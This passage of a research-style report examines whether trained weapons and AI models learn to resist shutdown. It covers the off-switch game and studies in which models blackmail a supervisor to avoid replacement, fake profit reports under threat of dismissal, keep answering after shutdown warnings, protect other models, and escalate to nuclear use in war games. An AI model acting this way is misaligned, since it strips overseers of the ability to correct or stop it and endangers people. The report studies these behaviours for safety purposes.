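where T is the average level of the trait, s is the trait's score in one attempt, and ω is the factor by which a training update changes the probability of that attempt. Behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in the attempts that training reinforces, whether or not it caused their success.

Suppose a simulated aircraft ignores its operator in 10% of flights, and these flights score slightly better because instructions often arrive late. If an update makes them 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, and their share rises from 10% to 12%. If each later update raises the ratio of these flights to the others by the same factor as the first, their share reaches about 46% after ten updates, even though the designers rewarded only good flying.

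Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training prompt included a suggested answer, but the model's reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. In runs where the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test by the end of training, and the formula closely tracked this change.

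In this experiment, training made the models more deferential to people, nearly the opposite of the aircraft example. The direction of the change depends on which traits happen to accompany success in training. The formula also implies that a trait that never appears in any attempt cannot spread, so training cannot reinforce ignoring orders if the simulated aircraft has no way to ignore them.

### The off-switch game

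*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, the machine can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure how good the action is.

Suppose an engagement is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the weapon fires without asking a human, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A well-informed human would allow the good engagement and stop the bad one, so deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

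Suppose shutdown also imposes a penalty s on the machine but not on the human. The original game does not include this penalty.

| Choice | Average value without a shutdown cost | Average value with cost s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire without asking | −2 | −2 |
| Propose the engagement and wait | 6 | 6 − 0.4s |
| Switch itself off | 0 | −s |

Deferring is better than firing without approval when 6 − 0.4s > −2, which means s < 20. When s is above 20, firing without approval has the highest value, even though it does harm on average.

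A penalty for losing the machine could create this loss of reward if it also applies to shutdown. Missing later engagements could create it too. If the expected reward from each later engagement is 6 points and shutdown would make the machine miss four of them, s is 24. Rewarding survival directly can therefore affect an operator's control in the same way as rewarding other goals that survival helps the machine achieve.

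The result also assumes that a refusal shuts the machine down. If the human can cancel the shot while leaving the machine on, the penalty disappears and deferring yields 6 again. If a refusal still means shutdown but the machine can hold fire without asking, at a value of 0, it never has a reason to fire without approval in this example. But once s exceeds 15, it does better to hold fire than to ask, which may leave the unit undefended. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep the control that stops a shot separate from the one that turns the weapon off.

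#### When the human can be wrong

In the original game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never does worse by deferring to a human who always judges correctly. If the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, deferring is strictly better because the human's decision gives it new information. If the machine is certain of the action's value, deferring has no benefit and may lead to a worse result if the human makes mistakes.

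Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler is unlikely to know when to use it. Supporters of automatic mode reason similarly about crews who have only seconds to judge a missile attack.

Overconfidence makes this reasoning dangerous. The illustrative classifier from earlier catches 99% of hostile tracks, but in traffic like that over Iraq only about 20% of the tracks it flags are hostile. If a machine uses 99% as the probability that a flagged track is hostile, with the same values of +10 and −20, it calculates 9.7 for firing alone and 9.9 for deferring to a perfect human. Firing alone then appears better if the human makes the wrong decision more than about 2% of the time. At the true probability of 20%, firing alone would lose 14 on average.

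Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled an imperfect human, but assumed that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg made their worst mistakes when lives were at stake. The game also has no penalty for waiting, while a crew facing a supersonic missile may lose its only chance to fire if it waits. The theorem therefore applies best when the weapon has time to ask, the operator has good information, and the software represents its own uncertainty accurately.

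### The story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. But the drone "got its points by killing that threat", Hamilton said, according to Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied*. In his account, the drone killed its operator when refused permission. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

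News outlets, including The Irish Times in *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), reported the story as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke". According to the correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and "we've never run that experiment". The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* reports that an Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

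The story is therefore not evidence of how trained drones behave. It also isn't quite about self-preservation, since the operator threatened the drone's score, not its survival. It illustrates a badly designed reward. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator approves six attacks. Following orders earns 60 points, while removing the operator and attacking all ten earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator cuts that to 50, but destroying the tower instead still earns 100.

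If the drone earns points only for approved attacks, it still earns 60 points by obeying and none by silencing the operator. Hamilton called the outcome plausible, but it could happen only if the designers rewarded unapproved attacks, let the drone fire without permission, and included the operator or the tower in the simulator as something it could hit.

### Narrow controllers and limited rewards

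Chess programs fit Omohundro's argument poorly. They play better than any person but do not resist being switched off, because they choose only among moves on the board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a project at Utrecht University, objects to treating existing AI as goal-seeking in Omohundro's sense. A trained gun controller could be just as narrow. If it receives only radar tracks and can only aim and fire, it may not represent an operator or an off switch at all, and so could not plan around either.

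But a narrow controller could still learn harmful self-protective behaviour. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without any concept of what a reward was. Similarly, if a lost radio link usually came just before an attack in a weapon's simulator, the controller could learn to fire sooner whenever the link failed, even without a general goal of survival. This would endanger an operator who cut the link and drove up to recover the weapon.

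The objection is weaker for a weapon that uses a language model to plan its missions. Such a model has learned about operators, orders and shutdown from text, which is partly why researchers use language models for laboratory experiments on self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a bad outcome.

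Designers can also give points only for authorised shots, avoid penalising losses that an operator ordered, and include recalls and shutdowns in the training. Some evidence suggests that training responds predictably to such choices. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, across 318 training runs, between language models' predicted and actual gains on each rewarded behaviour.

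Training can also directly reward accepting correction, a trait that AI researchers call corrigibility. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded corrigibility, truthfulness and similar traits. In one open model, the improvement extended to subjects outside the training, but the effect was much weaker in other models. Varied training also does not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find it in another open model.

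These measures work best when designers can list the ways a weapon might interfere with its operators. That is realistic for a gun with a few actions, but much harder for a drone that plans its own route, manages its own communications and chooses when to fire. A power switch that the software cannot control would still work whatever the policy had learned, if the operator could reach it safely and in time.

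## Experiments on self-preservation in AI models

Researchers have used video games, language models and simulated wars to test whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations. They do not seem to have tested this in weapon controllers, so applying the results to weapons requires extra assumptions.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs through a level full of obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same points in training as going to the coin.

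Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as a case where a system has the abilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. A weapon with this fault would fire accurately, but at the wrong target.

Another game is closer to self-preservation because the agent pursued something that was only a means to its reward. It earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned nothing. A weapon could learn to pursue survival in the same way, and might keep protecting itself after an operator has ordered it to stop.

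In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss it much less often. In a maze game, the reward was moved around within a corner area during training, and the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large. A defensive drone trained with one friendly helicopter on one route might fail in the same way. The researchers knew which ambiguity they had built into each game, but a weapon's designers may not know what ambiguity their training contains.

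### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much broader kind of spread in language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure or when insecure code was presented as teaching material. The apparent purpose of the examples therefore mattered as well as their content.

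Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Rewarding a model for wrong answers in reinforcement learning also produced it. Models that learned to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training the insecure-code model on just 200 harmless examples removed the effect.

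One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned from human writing. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in ordinary models by strengthening single features. They traced these features to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small group of such features during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

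Other researchers doubt that characters are the right explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues for studying how the training data generalizes instead of describing models in human terms. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers even after fine-tuning on harmless preferences, at 5.9% of coherent answers for one set of preferences and 4.5% for another, close to the 4.0% that an earlier study found with malicious code. Misalignment also spreads unevenly across questions, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict this spread from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the cause unresolved and warns that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rates.

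If the character explanation is right, the risk depends heavily on what kind of system controls the weapon. A gun controller trained from scratch on radar tracks has had no training on stories about villains, so learning to protect itself should not make it generally malicious in this way. A language model that plans a drone's missions could be affected, because its training text includes such stories. Training it on examples of shooting down missiles would probably still do little harm, because the purpose is legitimate. Examples in which the drone saved itself by disobeying an order would be more worrying.

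### Training self-preservation directly

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, deliberately trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. The training examples were single questions and answers. In one version, the answers gave explicit first-person reasons for staying on, such as the loss of accumulated context and unfinished work. In another, they still recommended keeping the system running but gave mostly practical reasons.

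The researchers then tested the models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Another AI model talked to each one for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The version with explicit first-person reasons scored highest. In one scenario it played a university help-desk assistant and kept recommending that it stay available during a system change, although the user had asked only for a short incident note. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, for clear advocacy without refusal or deception.

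The behaviour therefore spread from single answers to longer conversations, but the subject stayed much the same. The test did not show whether a model trained to argue against being replaced would also harm someone to prevent it. The result does suggest that explaining to a mission-planning model why it must not be lost could make it more protective of itself than practical instructions would.

### Threats of replacement

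In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested AI models as agents in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The highest blackmail rate among the models tested was 96%, according to *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025).

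These rates come from scenarios built to leave the model no acceptable way to achieve its goals. Anthropic found that models generally preferred ethical options when these were available, and it knew of no case of the behaviour in real use. The tests are good evidence that safety training did not reliably prevent the behaviour, but they cannot show how often it would occur in ordinary work.

*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, five times each, as the financial manager of a simulated company. The models were warned that they would be dismissed if the company made consecutive losses. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years, but by the third year of losses, 14 of the 20 reports contained a faked profit. The profitable years are a weak comparison because there was no loss to hide. Running the loss-making years without the threat of dismissal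 would better show whether the threat caused the faking.

The same researchers tested 20 models on 1,000 scenarios. Each scenario offered a safe option that might get the model shut down and a harmful one that would preserve it. Each model wrote one answer for users and a second, hidden "inner thought". GPT-5-Chat picked the harmful option in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never picked it in either, but refused to choose in 68% of cases. Asking for a hidden answer as well as a public one may encourage a model to play a character with something to hide, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of how the model would act as an agent.

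### Orders to shut down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026).

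A Google DeepMind team suspected that the instructions were to blame, since they directed the model to finish the problems but did not specify whether a shutdown took priority. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro with clearer instructions.

| Model | No advance instruction on shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown has priority |
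|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Palisade) | 88–95% resisted | 0% | Not needed |
| o3 (Palisade) | 88–95% resisted | 2% | Not reported by Thorstad |
| Grok 4 (Palisade) | 88–95% resisted | 72% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (DeepMind) | 93% did not comply at once | 16% | 0% |

DeepMind used a stricter standard, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Under the team's clearest instructions, which also told the model exactly how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the team told it that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time the shutdown order came after it had finished its work. This is fairly strong evidence that the unfinished task, not survival for its own sake, caused most of the resistance. It does not rule out rare resistance, since a true rate of up to about 0.3% would be consistent with no failures in 1,000 runs.

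In the comments on the DeepMind post, one commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what the theory of self-preservation predicts. On this view, the clear instruction outweighed the model's reason to stay on but did not remove it. A co-author replied that protecting one current task differs from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gives little evidence of such a tendency.

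Both explanations are a problem for an operator trying to stop a weapon. A drone ordered to protect a ship until midnight and then told at eleven to switch off has conflicting orders, like a model told to shut down before it has finished its maths problems. If ambiguity is the cause, designers can fix much of the problem by ranking a shutdown order above the mission. But they have to do this before deployment, and a controller that can't process language would need to learn the ranking in training.

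Thorstad also notes that nothing in the maths test could cause serious harm, that it was a single task, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4. The test is therefore weak evidence for claims about catastrophic loss of control. A weapon needs a stricter standard, though, because one with even a 2% chance of ignoring a stop order could kill someone.

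#### A robot dog

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room, and a person could press a large red button to shut the robot down. After seeing someone press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation but did not eliminate it.

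The robot dog test is closer to the situation of an uncrewed vehicle than a maths test is, because the dog had a patrol to complete and a human could visibly interrupt it. But ten physical trials are too few for a useful estimate, and the true rate of shutdown resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The dog was also unarmed. As with the maths problems, it is hard to tell self-preservation from finishing the job, because shutting the dog down interrupted its patrol.

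Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which AI models also acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew other models were present in the scenario. If a group of uncrewed vehicles behaved the same way, the others might resist when an operator tried to switch one off.

#### How far the tests can be trusted

Shutdown tests are harder to interpret if a model suspects that the situation is not real. In a third of the DeepMind experiment's runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and did not comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

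*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for both self-preservation and goal misgeneralization as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of either behaviour. No study did well on whether its findings would hold outside the test. The review covered models available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

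### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early war-game study in which copies of one language model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations.

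All five models escalated to some extent, even when no conflict had begun. In that situation, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. An untuned version of GPT-4, with no safety training, chose them 7% of the time. Some models justified a first strike as a way to remove a threat, which resembles firing on hostile intent. The researchers called the study a proof of concept and warned that the results depended on the prompts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models.

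In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

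Deadlines had the clearest effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadlines resemble the time pressure on an air-defence crew, but they came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. A game with a last turn also rewards a final gamble more than a real conflict does, because a real state has to live with the consequences.

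The framing of a prompt can make models escalate more or less. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after prompts that emphasised coercion, while prompts about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Rules of engagement might similarly restrain a language model, though a prompt that stresses danger to the model's own unit could weaken the effect.

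The models in these games were protecting fictional countries, and nothing threatened the computers running them, so the games didn't test whether the models would protect themselves. The opponents' identities were also clear. The games are therefore better evidence of how models would advise political leaders than of how a defensive weapon would decide whether a radar track is a missile.

### Penalties for being shot down

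Air-combat researchers often include survival in the reward. Their published designs show how differently they value it:

- *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 5 points when an aircraft crashes or an opponent destroys it, and 0.1 points for each shot it fires.
- *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 2 points when the aircraft is destroyed and 2 when it destroys a friendly one.
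- *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) applies a survival penalty when a missile is approaching, so that the aircraft learns to evade it.

In the first design, the penalty for a shot is one-fiftieth of the penalty for losing the aircraft. If we ignore the other rewards, shooting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of loss by more than two percentage points. In the second design, the penalties are equal, so the firing threshold from the earlier formula is 50%.

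That threshold has little effect in these simulators, because the software identifies enemies for the aircraft. The second design lists the nearest opponent and the nearest friendly aircraft as separate inputs. A trained aircraft could still hit a friendly one by accident, but unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, it never has to decide whether an unknown track is friendly.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) comes closer to varying the value of survival. It describes two controllers for a simulated dogfight, trained with slightly different rewards for gun shots. The aggressive one took the most damaging shots even if this exposed it to a counter-attack, while the conservative one tried to keep a safe scoring position. The difference in reward therefore changed how much risk the aircraft accepted. But the comparison covered tactics against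 a known enemy and did not measure mistaken attacks.

### The missing experiment

No public study appears to have trained a weapon controller to protect itself and then measured how often it wrongly engaged friendly or civilian objects. No public study of ship defence seems to have varied the penalty for losing the ship, either. There is therefore no direct experimental evidence on whether self-protection in a trained weapon would spread.

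Researchers could study self-preservation in a simulator. Suppose an uncrewed boat has a gun and receives imperfect radar tracks, with identification friend or foe (IFF) replies that sometimes fail. Hostile missiles, friendly jets and airliners pass nearby. The researchers would train separate controllers with different penalties for losing the boat, while keeping the penalty for destroying a friendly aircraft at 1.

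Raising the penalty for losing the boat from 1 to 5 to 20 lowers the firing threshold from 50% to 17% to 5%, so even a controller that learned its reward perfectly would hit more friendly aircraft. More mistaken shots alone would therefore not show that self-protection had spread. The researchers would need to compare the trained controller with a benchmark program that calculates the probability that each track is hostile and fires only above the threshold. If the benchmark hits 40 friendly aircraft in a test and the trained controller hits 55, the reward does not explain the 15 extra mistakes.

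They would then test the controllers in situations missing from training.

| New situation | Correct response | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly helicopter with working IFF comes to recover the boat | Hold fire | The controller learned to shoot at anything that approaches |
| The radio link fails, but nothing is attacking | Hold fire | It learned to treat a lost link as a threat |
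| An operator orders "hold fire" during a real attack | Hold fire | Avoiding loss outweighs an order |
| An operator orders shutdown after an identical boat has taken over the mission | Shut down | It protects itself even when its task no longer depends on it |

The last test avoids the main weakness of the shutdown experiments, since the mission continues whether or not the first boat stays on. The controller must have a way to disobey, or the test will show nothing. Its training should also include some ordinary orders, or it may ignore a shutdown order simply because it does not recognise it.

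The researchers should repeat the whole experiment with different amounts of variety in training, such as having friendly aircraft approach the boat in 0%, 2% or 10% of episodes. If the CoinRun result carries over, even 2% should prevent many of the mistakes. They should also train each version several times from different random starting points, because the same reward can produce different policies.

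Detecting rare mistakes requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful engagements from 0.1% to 0.2% of friendly tracks, the researchers would need about 23,500 friendly tracks for each of the two controllers they compare. A simulator could generate these easily. The results would show whether the unexplained mistakes and disobeyed orders increase as the penalty for losing the boat rises, though they would not give the error rate of a real weapon. Invented missiles and aircraft would be enough to test for that pattern, so a first version would need no secret data.
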